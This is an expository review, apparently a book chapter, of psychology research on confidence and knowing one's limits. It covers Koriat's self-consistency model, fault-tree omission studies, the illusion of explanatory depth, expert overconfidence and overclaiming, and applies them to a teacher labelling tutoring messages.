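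People are also more confident in an answer when it comes to mind easily. Kelley and Lindsay (1993) had people read a list of words before a general knowledge test. The list included correct answers to the questions and plausible wrong ones. People who had just seen a wrong answer gave it more often, faster and with more confidence. For instance, people who had read "Hickok" were more likely to give it as Buffalo Bill's surname, which was actually Cody.

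Koriat (2012) later extended his account to questions with two possible answers. In his self-consistency model, a question brings to mind a handful of thoughts, such as facts, associations and hunches, and the person chooses the answer that most of them support. The larger the majority, the more confident the person feels and the faster they choose, which is why people tend to feel surer of answers they reach quickly.

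An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that, of all the thoughts a question might bring to mind, 70% favour answer A and 30% favour answer B. Each person draws seven thoughts at random and goes with the majority. The chance that a person chooses A is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{7-k} \approx 0.87$$

Among people who choose A, an average of 74% of the thoughts they drew agree with their answer, compared with 61% among those who choose B. So people who choose the popular answer are also more confident on average.

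This calculation is the same whichever answer is right. If A is right, the people who answer correctly are also more confident, so their confidence is a good guide. If A is wrong, 87% of people make the same mistake, and they are more confident than the 13% who answer correctly. Koriat (2008) found that on general knowledge questions where most people chose the wrong answer, confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

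The reversal could be a problem for anyone who settles a disagreement between two annotators by siding with the more confident one. In another 2012 paper, Koriat paired people's answers after the fact and took the more confident answer from each pair. This improved accuracy on questions most people got right and reduced it on questions most people got wrong.

The model's weakness is that nobody can observe the seven thoughts. Koriat infers how far they agree from how many people choose each answer and how often one person repeats a choice when asked again. Other theories of confidence could also predict that people feel surer of popular answers. But the main point doesn't depend on the details of the sampling. People judge an answer by what comes to mind for and against it, and they have no separate way to check whether those thoughts are representative.

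This could explain how the teacher labelling tutors' messages came to believe that a question is never a hint. Perhaps she remembers only the questions "Does that make sense?" and "Shall we go on?". Neither is a hint, so both examples support her rule and she feels certain of it.

### Sure at a million to one

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments on causes of death that produced some of the most extreme confidence on record. In these experiments, 66 people looked at pairs of causes, chose which one killed more people in the United States, and stated the odds that their answer was right. Another 42 people answered general knowledge questions and gave odds in the same way.

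| Stated odds of being right | Share that should be right | Share right, causes of death | Share right, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| 3:1 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| 10:1 | 91% | 66% | 74% |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% | 88% |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 94% |

People who gave low odds were well calibrated. Higher odds went with more right answers, but the odds grew far faster than accuracy did. In the experiment on causes of death, people who said a million to one should have said nine to one. Almost a quarter of the answers in that experiment came with odds above a hundred to one.

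To test whether people were just careless with big numbers, the researchers offered some participants a bet on every answer to which they had given odds of 50:1 or more. For each of these answers, the participant would pay a dollar if it was wrong. The experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and pay the participant a dollar if the chip was red. The bet favoured anyone whose odds were accurate. Most participants were eager to play, and they lost so much that the researchers gave the money back. In another experiment, people first had a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. They did somewhat better, but only 83% of the answers they rated at 50:1 or higher were right.

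Suicide killed more Americans than homicide in the figures the researchers used, about 24,600 a year to 18,860. Yet in the first experiment, 30% of people gave odds of more than 50:1 that homicide kills more. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people were so certain because homicides are easier to recall, and they treated this ease as evidence without realising how weak it was.

Newspaper coverage is a likely reason homicides are easier to recall. Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two local papers in alternate months over a year. The paper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 homicide deaths and 29 suicides, and the one in New Bedford, Massachusetts, reported 208 and 19. Across 41 causes of death, people's estimates correlated with the two papers' coverage at 0.89 and 0.85, after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. As Slovic and colleagues point out, the influence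 could also run the other way, with papers printing what their readers already think important. Nobody in these experiments measured how easily each participant recalled a homicide, so it is plausible that ease of recall makes people more certain, but the evidence here is indirect. Kelley and Lindsay's experiment is better evidence because they changed the ease of recall directly.

Juslin's objection that researchers choose misleading questions applies to pairs like this one. The objection is fair when the results are used to estimate how overconfident people are in daily life. It matters less here, because researchers can use misleading questions to see what people's confidence depends on.

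### What happens when causes are left off a list

In the homicide example, people relied too much on what came to mind. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also studied what people do about things that don't come to mind. A fault tree is a branching chart of the ways something can go wrong, which engineers use to estimate the risks of complex systems. The one in the study showed why a car might fail to start.

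The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "All Other Problems". The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many each branch would account for. One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees missing three of the six main branches. In the instructions, the researchers told all the students that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and that this was why the chart had a branch for other problems.

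If students with a shortened tree had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have put them under "all other problems". Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still on the page:

| Branch | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
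| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

In the middle group, "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, which is its share in the full tree plus the shares of the three missing branches. It rose only to 14.0%, and even that small rise doesn't show that the students thought of the missing causes. The estimates had to add up to 100%, so if the students had forgotten the missing causes completely and kept everything else in proportion, "all other problems" would still have risen to 12.8%, only 1.2 percentage points below the actual figure.

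The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the one without starting, ignition and mischief. A mechanic obviously knows that cars have ignition systems, and the mechanics who saw the full tree blamed ignition for 24.8% of failures. The same calculation for all three groups gives these figures for "all other problems":

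| Group | If they had forgotten the missing causes | Actual estimate | If they had remembered all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were, which is a little harsh. The mechanics gave the missing causes about a third of the weight they should have had, while students with the same tree gave them about 4%. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were so few mechanics. But even the mechanics gave the missing causes less than half the weight they should have had, although they dealt with the subject every working day.

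In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This matters more than how they divided up the failures, because leaving causes off the list made the whole system look safer.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the same tendency in hospitality managers, so the effect isn't limited to cars or students. They removed six of the twelve causes listed on one branch of a fault tree. According to Russo and Schoemaker's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers assigned very little of those six causes' probability to "all other".

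### Did people really forget?

The researchers called their result "out of sight, out of mind", but people might underestimate "all other problems" for other reasons. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) give availability, credibility and ambiguity as possible explanations.

The original explanation is availability, meaning that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. A heading such as "all other problems" brings few examples to mind.

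Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the chart. A student may well think of the ignition, notice that it isn't listed, and conclude that ignition faults must be rare. The instructions encouraged this by describing the listed branches as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, which suggests that anything unlisted is minor. People who reasoned like this remembered the unlisted causes but trusted a misleading document.

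Ambiguity means that the boundaries between branches are unclear, so people can file a missing cause under a branch that remains. Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued that people redefine the remaining categories in this way. The students' figures partly support the idea. When battery, fuel and engine disappeared, the share for ignition more than doubled, while the share for mischief rose by less than half. This fits the idea that students filed some battery faults under ignition, since nobody would file them under mischief. But when starting, ignition and mischief disappeared, the three remaining branches all grew by similar proportions, between 53% and 64%. A faulty starter motor is much easier to mistake for a flat battery than for a fuel problem, so refiling alone should have raised the battery's share more than the fuel system's.

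A fourth explanation is that the number of branches influences people's judgments. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed possibility an equal share, and then adjust too little. With seven branches, each starts at about 14%, and with four, at 25%. This also explains why Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seems more important when the chart splits it in two, since it then gets two equal shares instead of one. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the general effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

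Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment. A student who started "all other problems" at 25% and remembered three major causes that belonged there would have raised the figure. Instead, the students' averages fell to 14.0% and 22.7%, and the mechanics' average fell to 21.5%. Whatever number they started from, they adjusted it as though little belonged under that heading.

It is also unclear which estimate was wrong. The researchers didn't know how often the ignition is the reason a car fails to start. The 46.8% figure is an estimate from other students who saw every branch, and they may have exaggerated. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) makes this a serious possibility. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and an event seems more likely when its description lists its parts. Listing the parts can remind people of causes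 they had overlooked, but it can also make unlikely causes seem more important than they are. So the experiments show that people's estimates depend on what is listed, but not that the longer list gives the truer estimate.

The finding about the mechanics is probably the most important for explaining why people miss things. The mechanics knew all the missing causes, and the page included a general reminder to allow for whatever the chart had left out, but this did little to make them count the specific causes they knew. Availability, trust in the chart and unclear boundaries may each have played some part.

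### The illusion of explanatory depth

A person can also overlook gaps in something they think they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People believe they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until they have to explain it.

The two Yale psychologists first taught participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, middling and thorough explanations. Participants then rated how well they understood a long list of devices and natural phenomena. Next, they wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how a few of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated how much they had known at the start.

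The first experiment had only 16 participants, but Rozenblit and Keil repeated the result with other groups. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge began near the middle of the scale and fell by roughly one point after they tried to explain the device and answer the question. They discovered through these attempts that they knew less than they had claimed, without anyone telling them they were wrong.

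Rozenblit and Keil tested whether the ratings fell simply because writing is tiring or because any difficult exercise makes people more modest. They repeated the exercise with knowledge of facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as how to bake biscuits) and stories (such as the plots of well-known films). Ratings for these fell much less or not at all. If the exercise simply made people more modest, these ratings should have fallen as much as the others.

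Rozenblit and Keil gave several reasons why explanations differ from facts. Someone asked for the capital of Brazil either comes up with a name or doesn't, so they can tell quickly and clearly whether they know it. An explanation has no obvious end, since one can always ask how the next part works. People also rarely explain devices to anyone, so they rarely find out that they can't. And when a device has visible parts, people may confuse what they could work out by looking at it with what they know without looking. In line with this, the illusion was stronger for devices with a larger share of visible parts.

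People can fail to notice a gap in their knowledge when cues make them confident and the missing part doesn't come to mind. A zip is familiar, everybody can use one, and a picture of the interlocking teeth comes to mind at once. Koriat's account predicts high confidence from cues like these. The slider's inner shape, which forces the teeth together, doesn't come to mind, so the person doesn't notice that they know nothing about it. Writing out the steps by which a zip works exposes the gap, because the second step has to follow from the first.

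Explaining how something works can reveal gaps in knowledge that listing reasons for a belief does not, because someone can list reasons without reaching a point where the next step is missing. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that people rated their understanding of a political policy lower after explaining step by step how it would produce its effects. They also reported that explaining made people's opinions more moderate, whereas listing reasons for an opinion did not. Later replications by Crawford and Ruscio (2021) confirmed the drop in ratings of understanding, which is the finding that concerns metaknowledge, but did not find that explaining moderates opinions.

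It is less clear how far this applies to categories such as "hint". The teacher's ability to recognise a hint is more like a skill than knowledge of a mechanism, and the illusion was weak or absent for procedures. But people in those experiments could put the procedures into words, whereas some of her knowledge may be tacit. A drop in confidence after writing could therefore mean that she understood less than she thought, or only that she can't express what she understands.

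### Listing what one does not know

If people are too confident partly because missing information doesn't come to mind, making them think of it should help. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested this in three studies in *Known Unknowns* (2017). They contrast their explanation with an older one, that people become overconfident because they look for evidence for their answer and neglect evidence against it. The older explanation led to the well-known remedy of asking people for reasons why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people who gave such reasons got 69.7% of two-option questions right, compared with 62.9% for people who didn't.

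A reasonable person responds differently to evidence against an answer than to missing evidence. Suppose someone has chosen which of two cars they think has the larger engine. If they then remember that the other car is heavier, they have a reason to switch. If they instead realise that they don't know whether either car is a saloon or an off-roader, they have no reason to switch, but they should be less sure of their answer.

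In the first study, 134 students answered general knowledge questions with two options. For three of the questions, they typed in every reason they had for feeling more or less confident. They later rated each reason from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (about something completely unknown). Most students listed more things they knew than things they didn't. For each extra point towards "unknown" in a student's average rating, confidence was about 3 percentage points lower and overconfidence nearly 4 points lower. The ratings predicted confidence better than a separate measure of how far the reasons favoured the chosen answer. But as Walters and colleagues acknowledge, people who already felt unsure may have written more about what they didn't know.

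The other two studies were experiments. In the first, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each. A third just answered. Another third wrote down two pieces of missing information that would have helped them choose, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" for a question about cars. The rest wrote down two reasons for an option they had rejected. In the second, 250 people answered two-option questions, which the researchers drew at random from a large database to avoid the criticism that they had picked misleading ones. Everyone answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten more with one of the two prompts.

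| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four options** | | | |
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Listing unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Listing reasons against | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| **Two options** | | | |
| Before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
| While listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |
| Before listing reasons against | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
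| While listing reasons against | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points in one experiment and by almost 5 in the other. As predicted, it made people less sure without significantly changing how many questions they got right. Listing reasons against an answer had less consistent effects. In the four-option experiment, it raised accuracy without changing confidence. In the two-option experiment, it lowered confidence slightly and did not improve accuracy.

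The paper's abstract says that considering unknowns was more effective than considering the alternative. That is fair for lowering confidence, but the two prompts did not differ significantly in either experiment at lowering overconfidence, which matters more. Someone who wants more right answers may prefer to ask for reasons against an answer, given the results from 1980 and from the four-option experiment.

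A prompt that lowers everyone's confidence could make well-calibrated people underconfident. Walters and colleagues looked for this in the two-option experiment by separating topics on which people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, from topics on which they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of US states. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on the first set of topics. On the second set, underconfidence rose from 2.6 points to 3.9, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The prompt seems to lower confidence mainly where people are overconfident, but the difference between the two changes was only marginally significant (p = 0.063), so this promising result still needs replication.

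The averages also don't show whether the prompt improves resolution. The difference between topics suggests that the prompt lowers confidence more where confidence is less deserved, but Walters and colleagues don't report whether it does so for individual answers. A teacher would need to know this to decide which labels to recheck.

The "all other problems" line in the car experiment allowed for missing causes without requiring anyone to name one. Walters and colleagues instead used a prompt that made people write down two specific things they didn't know for every question. No experiment here compares the two directly, but the results fit the idea that people need to search for particular gaps before the gaps affect their confidence.

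Even people who search carefully for what they don't know find only some of it. Walters and colleagues distinguish retrievable unknowns, which a person could recognise as missing if prompted, from unretrievable ones, which the person would first have to learn about. Their example is an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she knows that such weapons need enriched uranium but hasn't thought about it, the question "What don't you know?" may remind her that she has no idea whether Iraq has any. Someone who has never heard of enriched uranium couldn't give that answer. Walters and colleagues therefore expect the prompt to work only for people who know enough about the subject, although they did not test this.

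The end of the video is a retrievable unknown for the teacher, as the ignition system was for the mechanics. If she asked herself what information was missing before labelling "Watch this, it might help", she might well write "I haven't seen the video". This prompt is less likely to help with her rule that questions are never hints, because she doesn't think any information is missing. Asking for reasons against the rule might work better, since she would then look for a question that does help a student. If tutors have a way of giving hints that she has never come across, neither prompt will bring it to mind, and she would have to read more messages or ask someone who has seen it.

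## Whether experts know their limits better

Years of work in a subject could improve a person's metaknowledge or damage it. Someone who knows what usually matters can tell when a piece of it is missing. But experience also makes terms familiar and answers quick, and both make people feel sure. Sanchez and Dunning (2023) reviewed the research in *Are experts overconfident?* and found that it conflicts, with researchers using the word "overconfidence" for several things. Experts tended to rank themselves too low in the few studies that asked them to compare themselves with others, whereas studies that used economic models found experts overconfident. A project that relies on an expert's labels needs to know, more narrowly, whether she is less sure when she is wrong.

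### Experts in climate science, statistics and investment

Han and Dunning compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Everyone answered questions about the field and said how sure they were of each answer. Dinerstein (2024), a doctor commenting on the paper in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, reports that Han and Dunning chose the experts by title or degree and found the non-experts online.

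Dinerstein reproduces one question from each field. In climate science, people had to say whether the air had warmed by about 3.1 °C in the past 100 years. It has warmed by less than half that. In statistics, they had to say whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis, usually the assumption that there is no effect, has a 3% chance of being true. The correct answer is no, because a p-value of 0.03 means that results at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. In investment, someone puts up $500 and borrows another $500 to buy $1,000 worth of shares, which then lose half their value. The investor has nothing left, because the remaining $500 is owed to the lender.

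Han and Dunning's experts got more answers right than the non-experts, were less overconfident overall and were surer of their right answers. But they were also at least as sure as the non-experts when they were wrong, and their confidence was about as poor a guide to which of their answers were right. Dinerstein adds that the results were the same when Han and Dunning defined expertise by years of experience.

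The experts' lower overconfidence is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains that the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right, which is the hard-easy effect again. Dinerstein reports that once Han and Dunning allowed for question difficulty, the experts were no better calibrated than the non-experts and were more overconfident. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know".

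### Experts get different questions wrong

That conclusion depends heavily on wrong answers, and experts and non-experts don't get the same questions wrong. Experts can answer most ordinary questions, so the ones they miss may be mainly deceptive questions, where a wrong answer looks right. Patton and Dunning give two examples from geography. Americans are about 80% sure they know in which season the Earth is closest to the sun, but only 15% correctly say winter. They are about 65% sure where Africa lies relative to the equator, but only 24% correctly say that most of it is to the north.

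Specialists also encounter misleading cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 35% of participants correctly diagnosed one such lesion, with an average confidence of 6.3 out of 10. They were slightly less confident, at 6.1, about another case, which 54% diagnosed correctly.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A specialist and a newcomer answer the same 100 questions, each with two options. Anyone who knows an answer gets it right and is 95% sure of it. On 80 plain questions, anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, feels 55% sure and is right half the time. On the other 20, which are deceptive, anyone who doesn't know the answer chooses the wrong option and is also 95% sure. The specialist knows the answers to 76 plain questions and 10 deceptive ones. The newcomer knows 40 of those 76 plain answers and no deceptive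 ones.

| | Newcomer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 60% | 88% |
| Average confidence | 79% | 93.4% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 19 | 5.4 |
| Average confidence when right | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 75% | 88.3% |
| Resolution | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Wrong answers given with 95% confidence | 20 | 10 |
| Share right among answers given with 95% confidence | 67% | 90% |

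The specialist has the same profile as Han and Dunning's experts. Compared with the newcomer, she is less overconfident overall and more confident both when right and when wrong, but her confidence is no better at distinguishing her right answers from her wrong ones. Yet she is no more likely than the newcomer to be confidently wrong on any single question. Her errors are more confident on average only because her knowledge has removed nearly all the hesitant ones.

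Gaps in accuracy of this size are realistic. In a survey that Scroll.in describes, 207 climate scientists got 86% of questions about climate change right, compared with 60% for members of the German public.

Adjusting for difficulty may not solve the problem either. One way to adjust is to compare people on questions that each finds about equally hard. The specialist gets half of the deceptive questions right while feeling 95% sure, so she is overconfident by 45 points. The newcomer gets 60% right on the whole test and is overconfident by 19 points. This makes the specialist look much worse, but it compares her results on deceptive questions with the newcomer's results on mostly plain ones.

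None of this proves Han and Dunning wrong. A better test would compare experts and non-experts who gave the same wrong answer to the same question. In the invented example the two groups are equally sure, but real experts might well be surer, especially if they learned the error in training. A psychologist who picked up the usual misreading of p-values as a student may have relied on it for years, while someone who has never heard of a p-value can only guess what it means.

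The last row of the table matters more to someone who uses an expert's labels than confidence among wrong answers does, because it shows how far to trust a label that the expert is sure of. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025) gives figures of this kind for doctors who examined images of possible melanomas on the face. Accuracy rose with experience overall, but among diagnoses made with high confidence, it was between 75.9% and 79.9% in all four experience groups. A highly confident diagnosis was therefore about as reliable from a less experienced doctor as from a more experienced one.

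### Experts give narrower ranges

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, avoided some of these problems by using two groups, each expert in one topic and novice in the other. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry. For each question, people gave a low and a high figure, and were supposed to be 90% sure that the true figure lay between them.

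On questions about percentages, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the size of the numbers in the IT questions, which averaged over 27 billion. The students' ranges for these questions were much too narrow.

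Similar hit rates concealed a real difference in knowledge. Write $t$ for the true value, $m$ for the middle of the range and $g$ for its width. The range contains the truth when

$$|t-m| \le \frac{g}{2}$$

A range misses when its midpoint is further from the truth than half the range's width. Experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, but on the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower. If someone learns enough to halve their typical error and then halves the width of their ranges, they miss as often as before. The experts had in effect used their extra knowledge to be more precise rather than to miss less often.

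This argument has some merit, since an estimate that a house will sell for between $480,000 and $520,000 is much more useful than one of between $200,000 and $800,000. But the participants weren't asked for the most useful range, and people who rely on experts don't expect them to miss so often. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts to be right about 75% of the time, far more than the actual 44%. They expected novices to be right 48% of the time, which was much closer to the actual 41%.

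Other studies have also found that experts have little advantage when they give ranges. McKenzie and colleagues cite Önkal and colleagues (2003), who asked experts and novices to forecast exchange rates. The experts' best guesses tended to be better, but for both groups only 40% to 56% of the 90% ranges contained the actual rate. So if the teacher who is labelling tutors' messages says she is 90% sure that her codebook leaves between 2% and 4% of them undecided, her knowledge of teaching is a reason to take the middle of that range seriously, but not to trust its width.

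### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Overclaiming means claiming to know things that do not exist. It gives researchers a cleaner test of whether people recognise the limits of their knowledge. They mix invented terms into a list of real ones and ask people how familiar each term is. Anyone who claims to know an invented term is wrong, however expert they are.

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more familiarity with invented financial terms, such as "pre-rated stocks" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The link remained after the researchers controlled for actual knowledge. It was also specific to the subject, so people who felt expert in biology overclaimed about biology in particular.

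Atir and colleagues warned participants that some of the terms were fictitious, to test whether people who call themselves experts overclaim just to keep up appearances. The warning didn't weaken the link between feeling expert and overclaiming, which suggests that people weren't merely trying to impress. In the last study, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz to make them feel more expert, and these people then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist. The quiz changed little besides how expert they felt, so this is good evidence that the feeling itself causes overclaiming. One possible explanation, given in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, is that people who expect to know a subject mistake a term's vague familiarity for recognition.

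*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that true experts overclaimed less, while people who saw themselves as experts overclaimed more. According to the journal's summary, the protection from true expertise was modest across the 17 studies. It was greater among people who thought of themselves as experts, so the main concern is people who feel expert but aren't. Dunning describes a related result in his talk with Patton. People who did well on a science quiz were somewhat better at recognising true scientific statements, but they differed most from others in their ability to reject false ones.

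Being expert and feeling expert usually go together, since people who learn more tend to notice that they have. This is why a simple comparison of experts and novices can come out either way. Let $K$ be what a person knows and $F$ how expert they feel. As a rough sketch, suppose that knowledge reduces overclaiming by $a$ per unit and that the feeling increases it by $b$ per unit:

$$\text{overclaiming} = \text{constant} - aK + bF$$

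If each unit of new knowledge also makes the person feel $c$ units more expert, learning one more unit changes overclaiming by

$$-a + bc$$

Learning improves metaknowledge when $c$ is small and harms it when $bc$ exceeds $a$. The easy geography quiz raised $F$ while leaving $K$ almost unchanged, so overclaiming rose. The sketch leaves out the finding that knowledge protects self-described experts more than others, but it shows why the effect of learning depends on how fast confidence grows relative to knowledge.

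Some evidence suggests that people don't feel more ignorant as they learn more, contrary to popular wisdom. In *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, experts in history, medicine, physics and psychology thought themselves less ignorant of their own discipline than novices did, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The experts may have been right, because they did know more.

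How much people overclaim in a study also depends on how researchers set it up. In *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (2025), the same three psychologists propose that overclaiming varies with the information around the person making the judgement. The rate of overclaiming on one list of invented terms is therefore a poor guide to how often the same people would overclaim elsewhere.

### What a first course does to metaknowledge

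Beginners are the most likely to be more confident than their knowledge justifies. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) compared students in an introductory finance course with students in a course on another subject. Both groups rated their familiarity with real and invented financial terms at the start and end of the semester. Overclaiming, which means claiming to know the invented terms, rose by 56% among the finance students and 8% in the comparison group, according to the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025). The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, even when there was a financial incentive.

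Atir and Dunning repeated the study with a course on psychology and law. According to Dunning's talk, 83% of the students claimed at least some knowledge of made-up legal-psychological concepts by the end of the course. The comparison class claimed much less, though "some knowledge" is a low bar. Two years later, the researchers contacted as many of the students as they could, and those who had taken the course still overclaimed more.

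Students choose their own courses, so those who enrolled in finance might have differed from the others in ways that affected how they changed. Two further experiments avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to a short lesson on GPS or on another topic. The GPS lesson made people claim more knowledge of invented GPS terms. It also made them more confident about real GPS material the lesson hadn't covered, after Atir and Dunning adjusted for their test scores on that material.

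Atir and Dunning found two reasons. The lesson made people see themselves as more expert, as the easy quiz had done in the geography study. It also gave them a basic framework that a new term seemed to fit, so they could work out a plausible meaning and mistake it for something they knew. This second process is hard to avoid, because a good introduction is largely meant to help people make sense of new terms.

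Annotators get introductions too. The teacher might spend an hour explaining to her two assistants what hints are and how tutors use them. Afterwards, they will probably label ordinary messages better. If the GPS results carry over, they may also feel that they understand kinds of message she never mentioned, and make a plausible guess when she would have wanted them to ask. INFORMS reports the researchers' advice to discuss a course's limits explicitly, give low-stakes quizzes and have students explain things to each other. The teacher could spend part of the hour on what she knows the codebook doesn't cover.

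### The curse of expertise

Long study brings a different problem, because people forget. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) extended work on the illusion of explanatory depth by asking whether experts are better at predicting how well they can explain their subject.

In Fisher and Keil's research, how well people with more education knew their limits depended on how they had learned the subject. They accurately judged their ability to explain topics they knew from everyday life, a kind of knowledge Fisher and Keil call passive expertise. But they too overestimated how well they could explain topics from their university major. After writing out full explanations, they were surprised by how limited their understanding was. Fisher and Keil think this is because graduates remember once mastering the material but don't realise how much of the detail they have forgotten.

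Someone who works in a subject every day presumably remembers more of its detail than a graduate who studied it years ago, but practice only refreshes what the work requires. A teacher who responds to students all day may never have needed to state the distinctions between kinds of help that she learned in her training. She could still feel able to explain them until she starts writing a codebook.

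### Forecasters, bridge players and doctors

Some experts know their limits very well. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players were well calibrated about whether a contract would succeed, whereas amateurs were overconfident. Doctors often do much worse. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) found that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, although some of this may have been caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

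Experts judge their limits especially badly on difficult cases. When 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases online, they were right 55.3% of the time on the two easier cases and 5.8% of the time on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. The information arrived in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and before seeing those results the doctors could ask for further tests, second opinions or reference materials. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested.

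The doctors noticed some of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference materials on the harder cases. There were only two hard cases and nearly everyone got them wrong, so the size of the gap may reflect those cases as much as it reflects doctors. Physiotherapists showed somewhat more sensitivity to difficulty in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*. On an easy case, 94.5% of them chose the same diagnosis, and average confidence was 75.7 out of 100. The share choosing the most common diagnosis fell to 44.1% on a medium case and 41.7% on a difficult one, while confidence fell much less, to about 62 on both.

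Both studies show that a professional's confidence can stay fairly high on cases where it should fall sharply. Neither included laypeople, so they can't show that medical training makes people worse at judging the limits of their knowledge.

The usual explanation for the contrast with forecasters is feedback. A forecaster puts a number on the chance of rain and learns within a day whether it rained. She makes hundreds of these forecasts a year, and they have no effect on the weather. A bridge player learns within minutes whether the contract succeeded. A doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient gets better anyway or goes to someone else. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how researchers who once disagreed about whether to trust experts have largely come to agree since the 1990s that it depends on the conditions under which the experts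 learned.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, add that people often take silence as a sign of success. Doctors who hear nothing about their errors come to believe they rarely make any. Exams may have a similar effect. Dinerstein relays a suggestion that experts rise through a system that rewards correct answers and often doesn't penalise wrong ones, so they get much more practice at giving an answer than at saying they don't know.

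### Whether feedback can be taught in a hurry

If feedback makes the difference, training should be able to supply it faster than ordinary work does. Russo and Schoemaker describe an example from Shell in MIT Sloan Management Review. When newly hired geologists gave sites a 40% chance of producing oil, only one or two in ten of those wells did. Shell had them work through many past cases, state a probability for each and then learn what had happened. Afterwards, about four in ten of their 40% sites produced oil. This is a company's success story, not a controlled trial, so other changes could have contributed.

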